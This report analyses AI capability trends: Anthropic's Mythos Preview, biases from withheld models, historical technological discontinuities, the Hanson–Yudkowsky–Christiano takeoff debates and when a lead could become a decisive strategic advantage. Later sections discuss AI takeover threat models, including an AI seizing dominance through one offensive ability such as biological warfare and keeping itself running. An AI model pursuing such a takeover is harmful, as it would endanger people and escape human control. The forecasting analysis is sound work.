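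A single large increase in training compute would raise one model above the trend, and progress would then continue at its old pace. According to reported leaks, Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than the Opus series, which would also explain why Opus 4.7 stayed near the old trend line. Outsiders can't test this properly because Epoch AI's data don't include training compute for Anthropic's recent models.

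Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from research done by humans without significant help from AI. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details of the research are sensitive. Even if Anthropic is right, one breakthrough can raise the level of a trend without raising its slope, and Anthropic wrote in April that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. Whether AI help with research makes such leads compound is a separate question.

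Later models help to separate these explanations. If the score was lucky, the next models should fall back to the old trend line. If it came from a one-off increase in compute or a single breakthrough, they should follow a parallel line a few months ahead. If research has become permanently faster, their lead over the old line should keep growing.

Anthropic's best public score went from 150 with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 174 with Fable 5.2 less than a year later. At the frontier's usual pace, it would have risen about 14 points. After subtracting three points for a shift in the index itself, Anthropic gained 21, which is hard to attribute to luck. Catching up accounts for only about three of those points, since the company started three points behind the leader and ended five ahead. The rest could come from faster research or a second large increase in compute, but the public scores don't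 show which.

### The acceleration of 2024

The whole frontier had already sped up once, about two years earlier. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the record scores and found that they fit best when joined at 8 April 2024, with progress rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra parameters. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, dated to October 2024.

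The likely cause of the acceleration was reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these on 12 September 2024, after the estimated interval for the acceleration's date had ended. The mismatch probably comes from the method, which fits two connected lines. These can bend but can't jump, so a sudden rise in September shifts the estimated bend earlier. When Epoch AI later compared different curves, it got the best overall results from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

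Here, one laboratory publicly changed an industry's trend. OpenAI introduced the technique, held the record for about half a year, and then lost it to Google's version. The chart dates the change to 2024 because OpenAI released its models then. If OpenAI had kept them for internal use until Google had its own, the same discovery would have appeared on the chart about six months later, with Google in the lead.

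One objection to ECI is that it assumes the same S-shaped relationship between a model's ability and its score on every benchmark, with only the difficulty and steepness varying. Another plausible curve would rank the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them, and every slope depends on those distances. A second objection is that people design benchmarks for the models of the day. If newer tests separate similar models more finely than older ones, researchers using the index can distinguish a change in the tests from a change in the models only by relying on the assumed curve.

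METR's results also provide less independent confirmation of the acceleration than they seem to. Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where laboratories can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Of the four measures Epoch AI examined, only WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

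These objections cast more doubt on the size of the acceleration than on its existence. Reasoning models had a large advantage in mathematics and programming, and it persisted as laboratories released more of them. But a claim that general ability improved exactly 1.85 times as fast depends on the assumed scale, as do the slope ratios for Mythos Preview, which are based on fewer models and fewer suitable tests.

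### Models that are missing because they are strong

Every frontier trend leaves out unreleased models. If laboratories withheld models at random, the trend would have fewer data points but about the right slope. Anthropic, however, withheld Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Adding more public models doesn't correct the problem, because the withheld models differ systematically from the released ones.

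Omitting models from public data distorts a frontier trend more than it would an average, because the strongest model alone sets the record and leaving it out lowers the frontier. Apart from errors in measuring scores, the public frontier can therefore never be higher than the true one.

A constant delay between internal use and release does little harm to a forecast of public models. If the best internal model improves by s points a year and always comes out three months later, the public trend is the same line shifted by three months. A changing delay alters the slope. If d(t) is the delay at time t, the public record at that time equals the internal record at time t − d(t), and so

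public slope = s × (1 − growth in the delay per year, in years)

Suppose the internal frontier starts at a score of 160 and rises by 14 points a year, while the delay grows from one month to seven over two years. The delay then grows by a quarter of a year each year, so the public frontier rises by 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 points a year.

| Years from the start | Best internal model | Delay | Best public model | Difference |
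|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 1 month | 158.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 167.0 | 2.5 months | 164.1 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 174.0 | 4 months | 169.3 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 181.0 | 5.5 months | 174.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 188.0 | 7 months | 179.8 | 8.2 |

An analyst with only the public scores would report that progress had slowed by a quarter. If the lab then cut the delay back to one month, the public record would jump by seven points at once, and the analyst might announce a breakthrough even though the internal trend had not changed. A gradually shrinking delay would make progress look faster than it was. If the delay fell from seven months to one over two years, public scores would rise by 17.5 points a year.

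Nobody can recover the true slope from public scores alone, because a slope of 10.5 fits steady progress with a growing delay and slower progress with a constant delay equally well. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when laboratories began using their models internally.

A close rival limits the error. Suppose a second laboratory is three months behind the first and releases everything immediately. Its best public model is then always 3.5 points below the leader's best internal one. After eight months in the example, the leader's release delay exceeds three months, so the rival's models become the best public ones and the top public score starts rising by 14 points a year again. The forecast is nearly right, but the chart shows the leader falling behind when it is still three months ahead. A rival two years behind would not limit the error in this way, and the leader's release policy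 would determine the public trend.

### Known delays and outside tests

The known delays before public release are substantial, but too few and too varied to show whether they are growing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. According to Epoch AI's data, it announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, although it may have changed the model in between. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release anything as good at mathematics for months. Fable 5 became publicly available nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

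One of these intervals starts at the end of training and the others at an announcement, but none starts when employees first used the model in their work. Anthropic refers to "the initial weeks of internal use" of Mythos Preview, which didn't appear on any public chart. During those weeks, staff made several claims about the model's contributions to research, but when the company followed up, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed.

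Outside evaluators can provide some of the missing information if laboratories give them access. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, and Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about the research behind it than it published. Another outside group gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Mythos Preview had too little time to run many experiments, so Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound.

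A model that outsiders can access before release doesn't automatically appear on the public trend. Epoch AI gives a model a general ECI score only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. Its data list the early version of Mythos Preview without a score, and its list of record-setting models for April 2026 doesn't include Mythos Preview.

Even when a model is public, evaluators can be unsure what they have measured. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused some test questions because of its safety restrictions. Evaluators could count each refusal as a failure or pass the question to the weaker Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Independent evaluators could not test the restricted Mythos 5 because Anthropic didn't release it publicly.

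A withheld model may still affect other public data. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious software vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May, as companies began using Mythos Preview to search their code. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for a search on that scale. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

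## Can a single project jump far ahead of a technology trend?

Mythos Preview put Anthropic about five months ahead of its own trend. Some researchers expect a much bigger jump, in which one project pulls far ahead of every rival within months or even hours, and that a line fitted to earlier models would not predict. Others think this almost never happens in a field with many well-funded competitors. Both sides appeal to the history of other technologies, which includes a few enormous jumps, but most came from projects that had little competition or had to pass a physical threshold.

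### One insight or thousands of small ones

The argument began in 2008 on a blog shared by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities extremely fast. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's summary of the scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and applies it to its own system.

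Yudkowsky's case rests on feedback. Human researchers improve computers, but their own brains stay much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving the very thing that makes the improvements. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If y is the AI's ability, t is time and m is a constant, steady outside effort gives y = mt, while reinvestment gives

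dy/dt = my, and therefore y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1.

Yudkowsky expects a real system to be more extreme than this. He thinks either each improvement will make the next one harder and progress will peter out, or progress will run away. Progress is unlikely, in his view, to stay at a speed people can follow, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. In a slightly more general equation, dy/dt = my^k, where y is ability, the outcome depends on k. Percentage growth slows as ability rises if k is below 1, but ability reaches infinity at a finite date if k is above 1. With k = 1.5, m = 1 a year and a starting value of 1, ability reaches 4 after one year, 16 after 18 months and infinity after two years.

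Nobody knows the values of k or m for AI research. A reader of the original post pointed out that if m is small enough, even compound growth is slow. Another reader argued that human researchers and the human economy would still determine the speed of progress for the first years. Yudkowsky himself doubted that any mathematics could predict the path quantitatively.

He also argues that abilities may have thresholds. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans but have built nothing like a spaceship. In a nuclear reactor, where each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, a tiny change in the design can make a huge difference to the result. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, and grows by about the same factor if each is 1.001 times as large.

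Hanson replied with the story of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 it showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

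In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson describes innovation in general as many little things with an occasional bigger one. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (Hanson, 2018) proposes using citations to test whether a field's progress is unusually lumpy. Most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A field that advanced in unusually large lumps should have unusually unequal citations, and Hanson expected AI to look ordinary. He also noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Every field has the same spread of ranks, so the test could then miss a field with unusually large lumps.

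Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far ahead the best competitor gets. Its lead should be larger when competitors' resources differ greatly, when earlier wins help with later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It should be smaller when information leaks or when competitors share standards or buy from one another. More competitors also make the lead smaller. If each competitor's result is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and second-best falls from 1.13 standard deviations with two competitors to 0.67 with five and 0.54 with ten.

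Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added one item, how quickly a competitor can use its own output to improve itself. He thought this explained why humans took over the world and Engelbart didn't. The two therefore agreed on much of the theory but disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

### A slightly worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different case for smooth progress in the essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote and debate in a long online chat. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Christiano's "slow" version, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate, so even slow takeoff would be very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*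 distinguishes speed from discontinuity, because progress can be very fast without any sudden break.

Christiano argues from investors' incentives. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He concludes that slightly worse systems will already be everywhere, and their owners rich, by the time the most powerful one arrives. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting that before an AI can double the pace of research in days, weaker ones will have doubled it over a year and then over six months.

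Yudkowsky replies that a slightly worse version of a technology may be worth almost nothing. An hour before physicists in Chicago first started a self-sustaining chain reaction, their reactor was almost ready, but it wasn't producing nearly as much power as it did once the reaction started. He knows of no earlier cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. Regulation may also keep a weaker AI from earning much, because getting a product approved takes far longer than designing it.

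Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas engineers will try to make every AI as useful as possible, so usefulness should rise smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small change to a brain still produced a vast range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for, so changes like that must be possible.

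Neither was certain. Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The premise of a crowded field

Hanson and Christiano both assume that many funded competitors are trying to do nearly the same thing. Yudkowsky writes that, on Christiano's view, nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to powerful AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. That would require everyone to know which path was promising and be free to invest in it. Yudkowsky thinks technology rarely develops this way. The Wright brothers worked apart from most of the money going into transport, and work on the atomic bomb was a small part of military research until shortly before the bomb worked.

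Christiano largely agrees about what would happen if the premise failed. He attributes the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had written the best earlier programs. He estimates that the jump equalled a few years of progress. Newcomers can also produce big gains if they improve faster than the leaders and enter the field only once they are far ahead. His view of AI would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

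A project can jump far ahead of a trend by spending much more than any earlier project. Suppose each doubling of a project's budget adds the same amount to its performance, and the largest budget in the field normally doubles every year. A newcomer that spends 32 times as much as the previous largest project makes five doublings at once, which puts it five years ahead. In a crowded field, somebody would already have spent half as much as the newcomer, so the newcomer would be only a year ahead.

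Two of Christiano's guesses from 2021 can now be checked. He expected competitors to erode the high markup on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross margin instead rose from about 65% in the financial year ending in January 2022 to about 75% three years later, so a leader can keep a large advantage even when rivals have ample money and strong incentives to catch up. He also guessed that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, might earn up to $10 million a year at first and then double annually, which would give about $80 million in 2025 if it started in 2022. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code alone reached a run rate of $1 billion, as did Cursor, a rival coding tool from a start-up. Christiano badly underestimated the growth but was right that several companies would share it.

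Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, expects many competing AI projects. He compares the fear of one dominant AI to Marx and Engels' prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything, a prediction most scholars now reject. But some industries, such as advanced chipmaking, shrink to a handful of firms.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence about the future of AI, studied how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the results for 38 trends, including building heights and book prices. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier data as a straight line or an exponential, then calculated how many years it would have taken to make the same progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around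 the development of AGI* calls a record well above the extrapolation a discontinuity.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a simple example of such a jump. By 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material could do this had risen by about 0.41 degrees a year, to roughly 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 a new ceramic did it at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. Using more exact figures, AI Impacts (2015) calculated that this gain equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

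How far a project seems to jump ahead of a trend can depend heavily on the curve used to describe that trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The study had no long data series for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with British warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warship growth had been accelerating, roughly following a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

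Grace reports ten events that were each worth more than a century of progress and clearly stood out from any reasonable extrapolation. Another five were worth between ten and a hundred years, and 48 more departed from trends too irregular to judge. The ten large jumps made up about 14% of progress in an average trend but happened in only about 0.1% of years. If jumps were independent, someone who followed ten trends for ten years would have about a 10% chance of seeing one this large.

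These rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts searched for jumps and offered the public rewards for suggesting them, so it describes the results as a loose upper bound. Missing data could instead make the rates too low, because the researchers didn't count a jump as clear when the earlier records were poor. Most of the jumps they found came after 1800, when records improve. Grace also expects many small errors in the data, but not enough to add or remove more than about three of the ten.

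Discontinuities were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose, and none of them contained a jump of more than a century. Designers can usually push one feature far beyond the record if they sacrifice the others, but improving a whole product requires progress on many things at once.

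The rate of progress often changed after a jump. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 ceramic, the superconductor temperature record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times as fast as before. A forecaster who moved the old line up to the new level and kept its slope would have been wrong again within a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and it doesn't show how long the faster pace usually lasts. Progress can also stall after a jump, as it did when nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly 4,000 years.

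### Who was behind the ten jumps

AI Impacts didn't sort its ten large events by who caused them. The sorting below is this report's own, based on Grace's descriptions and general histories, and some entries are debatable. The last column gives the time until someone else roughly matched the result.

| Event | Years of earlier progress | Who was behind it | Matched after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | over 100 | Egyptian state | no known rival |
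| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 | Isambard Kingdom Brunel and a private company | about 40 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Cyrus Field and a private company | 8 years, by Field himself |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Field and a new company | 3 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | German military | 24 years, also by Germany |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | John Alcock and Arthur Brown, one of several competing teams | 8 years |
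| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 | Port authority of New York and New Jersey | 6 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | United States government, with British help | 4 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | Soviet government | 15 months |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | American university researchers | weeks |

Governments or other public bodies produced five of the ten jumps. Private companies that depended heavily on one determined person produced three, and open races between several teams produced the other two. One organisation could therefore jump far ahead even when others were trying to do the same.

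Forecasters can infer very little about how long a lead will last from the size of the jump. Nuclear weapons were a jump of 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosives, but the Soviet Union matched them in four years. The *Great Eastern* was a far smaller jump, yet it stayed the largest ship for about 40 years, mainly because nobody wanted a bigger one. The size of a jump, when measured in years of earlier progress, mostly reflects how slow the old trend was.

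A physical threshold helps explain five of the jumps: both telegraph cables, the flight, the bomb and the missile. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By the time planes had that range, they were already around four times as fast as the best liners. A missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic. The fastest transatlantic plane of 1945 flew at 288 knots, so the first successful missile had to beat the trend by a huge margin.

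Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump, although the record of Atlantic crossings gave no sign of it. The telegraph depends on a threshold too, because a cable that stops halfway carries nothing. Its jump also applied only to shorter messages. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner.

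Several other jumps came from doing something that nobody had much wanted to do before. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and it fired shells 25 miles into the air. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Earlier engineers could perhaps have built something similar but had little reason to. Brunel's giant ship never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay cables. The accepted theory of superconductors seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, which discouraged people from looking for it.

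Money explains the timing of some jumps better than their size. Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a transatlantic telegraph cable, putting in his own money and raising more after each failure. He spent most of the eight years between the first working cable and the next looking for support. Without him the cable might have come years later, but whoever laid it would still have cut the time to send a short message across the Atlantic from more than a week to minutes.

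The George Washington Bridge fits none of these explanations neatly. Its main span was nearly twice as long as the previous record, partly because its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a new theory that long decks could be much thinner than engineers had thought. An exceptional number of people also wanted to cross the river there.

### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are the largest of the ten jumps and the exception that Hanson himself gives. The study rates explosives by how much TNT matches one unit of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2. The Nagasaki bomb scored about 4,500. The earlier rise was one doubling every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, so a rough exponential estimate makes the jump equal to 5,600 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' fuller calculation gives about 7,000 years. A straight line through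 the same two early points would give three million.

However, AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion than ordinary bombs at the time, though its estimates are very uncertain. This fits Christiano's argument that value rises more smoothly than technical performance. But cost per tonne of TNT equivalent doesn't measure what the American government wanted, which was for one aircraft to be able to destroy a city.

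Every explanation that applies to the other cases also applies to the atomic bomb. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so dozens of technical advances added nothing to the explosion until they came together. Physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938, when a weapon was already worth an enormous investment. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Germany's programme remained small, and the Soviet Union made its own a priority only in 1945.

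The premise that Hanson and Christiano share failed for about four years. Many states wanted such a weapon, but only one paid for it in time. The gap closed quickly once the Soviet Union began spending on the same scale, with help from spies inside the American project.

### Chess, images and Go

The study included two AI trends, and neither jumped ten years ahead. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a single data point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead. That comparison is weak because the trend was extrapolated from just two earlier years of results.

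A ten-year threshold is also very hard to reach in a field that moves as fast as AI. At the recent pace of the capability index ECI, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, while the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 is only 44. The lack of discontinuities in AI therefore partly reflects how steep its trends are, since even a model that surprised everyone could fall short of the threshold.

Yudkowsky sees a better example in AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned Go by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of the game, and became stronger than the versions trained on human games. Hanson answered that one large advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large advances happen, just as one big earthquake doesn't much change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen. He added that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

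### AlphaFold at the protein contests

DeepMind provided a candidate for the second one. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and for decades researchers had tried to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Every two years a contest called CASP gives competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures other scientists have measured but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the chain a prediction puts close to the right place. A prediction that scores around 90 is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

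In 2016 the best entries in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, scored about 40 on the hardest proteins, not much better than ten years earlier. In 2018 DeepMind entered for the first time with AlphaFold, and its median score on those proteins was 58.9. The next two teams scored 52.5 and 52.4. Academic groups had also begun to use deep learning, and the best of them had gained about 12.5 points in two years, so most of the improvement since 2016 was not DeepMind's alone. At that rate, DeepMind's lead of 6.4 points was about a year of progress.

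AlphaFold's lead lasted about a year. In late 2019, an academic team that included David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington described trRosetta, a method that did slightly better than AlphaFold on the proteins from the 2018 CASP structure-prediction contest.

DeepMind won the 2020 contest by a much wider margin with AlphaFold 2, which it had redesigned almost from scratch. AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 on all the proteins and 87 on the hardest. Its typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. If the best academic group had kept gaining 12.5 points every two years, it would have reached 65 on the hardest proteins in 2020. AlphaFold 2 was 22 points above that, or about three and a half years ahead. If DeepMind had kept gaining at its own rate since the 2016 record,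 it would have reached 78, which puts AlphaFold 2 only one year ahead. These comparisons are rough, because each contest uses different proteins and points are probably harder to gain near the top of the scale.

Rivals again needed less time than the trend suggested. Baker's group had an outline of the method from DeepMind's talk at the contest, and by June 2021 it had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method and code in July. It stayed out of the 2022 contest, where many of the best entries built on AlphaFold 2. Rivals later caught up with AlphaFold 3 without having its code. DeepMind described that system in May 2024 but withheld the code for six months. Four months after the description, the start-up Chai Discovery released a model of similar accuracy.

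Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2 as a case where only DeepMind knew how to combine many ideas already available in the field. The 2020 contest result supports him, since nobody else had anything nearly as good. Christiano said in 2021 that he didn't know how many people worked on the problem or what a solution was worth, but guessed that its value was small. About a hundred groups entered the contest, but few had much money or a large engineering team. A large university could have paid for the final training run, which took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, but academics lacked a full-time team able to try hundreds of designs.

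AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 come close to the two lumps in a row that Hanson asked for. But both came from a rich laboratory entering a field of small competitors, where he and Christiano would also expect a jump. So they are weaker evidence about language models, on which several companies already spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

### Could one laboratory still jump ahead?

Today's leading AI laboratories couldn't get very far ahead by outspending each other. If OpenAI had taken over the chips of the other four leading laboratories overnight at the end of 2025, its compute would have grown about 3.5-fold. Even that is less than the compute used in the largest training runs normally grows in a year. In the early 1940s, by contrast, a government could multiply spending on nuclear research many times over because so little had been spent before.

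A jump would more likely come from a method that most investors are ignoring. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects such a jump. He thinks language models won't lead to superintelligence and that a small group will discover a very different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare when the potential profits are huge, though his exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

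Critics reply that researchers have already tried several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, and that these match it but don't substantially beat it. This suggests that most gains come from scale, though it is weak evidence about approaches unlike any of those already tried. Cheap computing makes such approaches easier to test. One commenter put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations, about the compute used to train GPT-3, at roughly $200,000 in 2025, an amount a small company could afford many times over.

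The group would also have to keep its discovery secret. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, describes three things as rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a one-in-ten chance and were independent of the others, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a reader objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would also advance suddenly. If those two always occurred together, the chance would rise to one in a hundred.

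Secrecy may be easier for a large laboratory than it was for DeepMind's protein team, which entered a public contest and published its method. A laboratory that found a better way to train AI could use it internally on hundreds of thousands of chips it already had. Rivals would have similar numbers of chips, so how long they stayed behind would depend mostly on how soon they learned the method.

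## When could a lead become decisive, and would the trend lines show it?

A lead of a few months matters little unless the leader can use it to put itself permanently out of rivals' reach. The extreme case is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the ability to achieve complete world domination. Because the term refers to an ability, a cautious actor might have the advantage and never use it. The definition also sets no minimum lead in months, points or dollars. The lead an actor needs depends on how fast technology is moving and how well others can defend themselves or copy the leader.

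### Dominance without a sudden jump

Much of the early debate assumed that an AI would gain this superiority by improving itself too fast for anyone to react, until it was far better than people at everything, including whatever a takeover required. Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that an AI might need only one offensive ability that beats the defences against it, and enough practical skill to keep itself running afterwards. Sotala's example is biological warfare, where containing a single outbreak can cost millions and defenders have to stop every attack because one success is enough for the attacker.

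Keeping itself running may be the harder part of a takeover for an AI. If it depends on power stations staffed by people, it would destroy itself by destroying the economy, though automation weakens the protection this gives people. An AI that cared about the people now alive would need more skill to take over than an indifferent one, because it would have to avoid the most destructive methods.

A general index such as ECI could easily miss a narrow advantage like Mythos Preview's in cybersecurity. Benchmark scores also don't measure how well hospitals or software companies can defend themselves, which is half of Sotala's comparison.

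Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario project, argued from military history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Paul Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects and no sudden break. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to dominate the world.

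Kokotajlo starts with how quickly weapons used to go out of date. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. Nobody can test these judgments, which he bases on a handful of cases.

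If a 30-year lead was decisive during the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be enough in a world moving ten times as fast, and less than four months would be enough in one moving 100 times as fast. In the scenario he describes, the leading project starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but by his own conversion they should equal 5 to 50 years. The lead would therefore reach 30 years only if progress was at least 60 times as fast.

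No country gained a decisive lead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its new machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo expects a company to keep secrets better than a whole economy, and he doubts that leaks would speed up along with research. The Soviet Union stayed four years behind even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in years

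Kokotajlo's argument relied on a simple model in which several projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use its own ideas and any published ones, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The leader doesn't have to outpace the rest of the world combined, because its rivals can't use one another's hoarded ideas either.

Suppose every project hoards all its ideas and doubles its stock of them each year. A leader with 200 ideas and a rival with 100 will have 6,400 and 3,200 after five years. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 3,200, but the rival is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart.

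In reality projects share many ideas, and then the gap in time can shrink. If the leader is D ideas ahead and the rival learns v ideas a year, then

lead in years = D/v

When research speeds up everywhere, v rises at once, but D grows only when the leader finds ideas that its rival doesn't. In the next table, the leader starts 100 ideas ahead, a lead of 12 to 16 months at the old pace. Research then becomes ten times as fast, so the leader learns 1,000 ideas a year. Each project keeps its own discoveries secret and learns everything else from public sources.

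| Leader's own ideas a year | Rival's own ideas a year | Public ideas a year | Lead at once | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 900 | 1.2 months | 1.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 300 | 200 | 700 | 1.3 months | 2.7 months | 8 months |
| 300 | 50 | 700 | 1.6 months | 5.6 months | 22 months |

If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, a lead of about a year shrinks to just over a month and hardly recovers. Kokotajlo noticed this problem a few months after publishing his argument and withdrew it. He had reasoned that faster progress shrinks the lead an actor needs, but had forgotten that it also shrinks the lead the actor has. If the lead in ideas stays the same, both leads, measured in time, fall by the same factor, and the speed-up doesn't bring anyone closer to dominance.

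One reader asked whether power might depend on how many extra ideas the leader has rather than on how far ahead it is in time, and Kokotajlo thought it might. That would help the leader less than it seems to. When 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, its secret advantage doubles from 100 ideas to 200 over five years, but both projects learn almost 5,000 new ideas over the same period.

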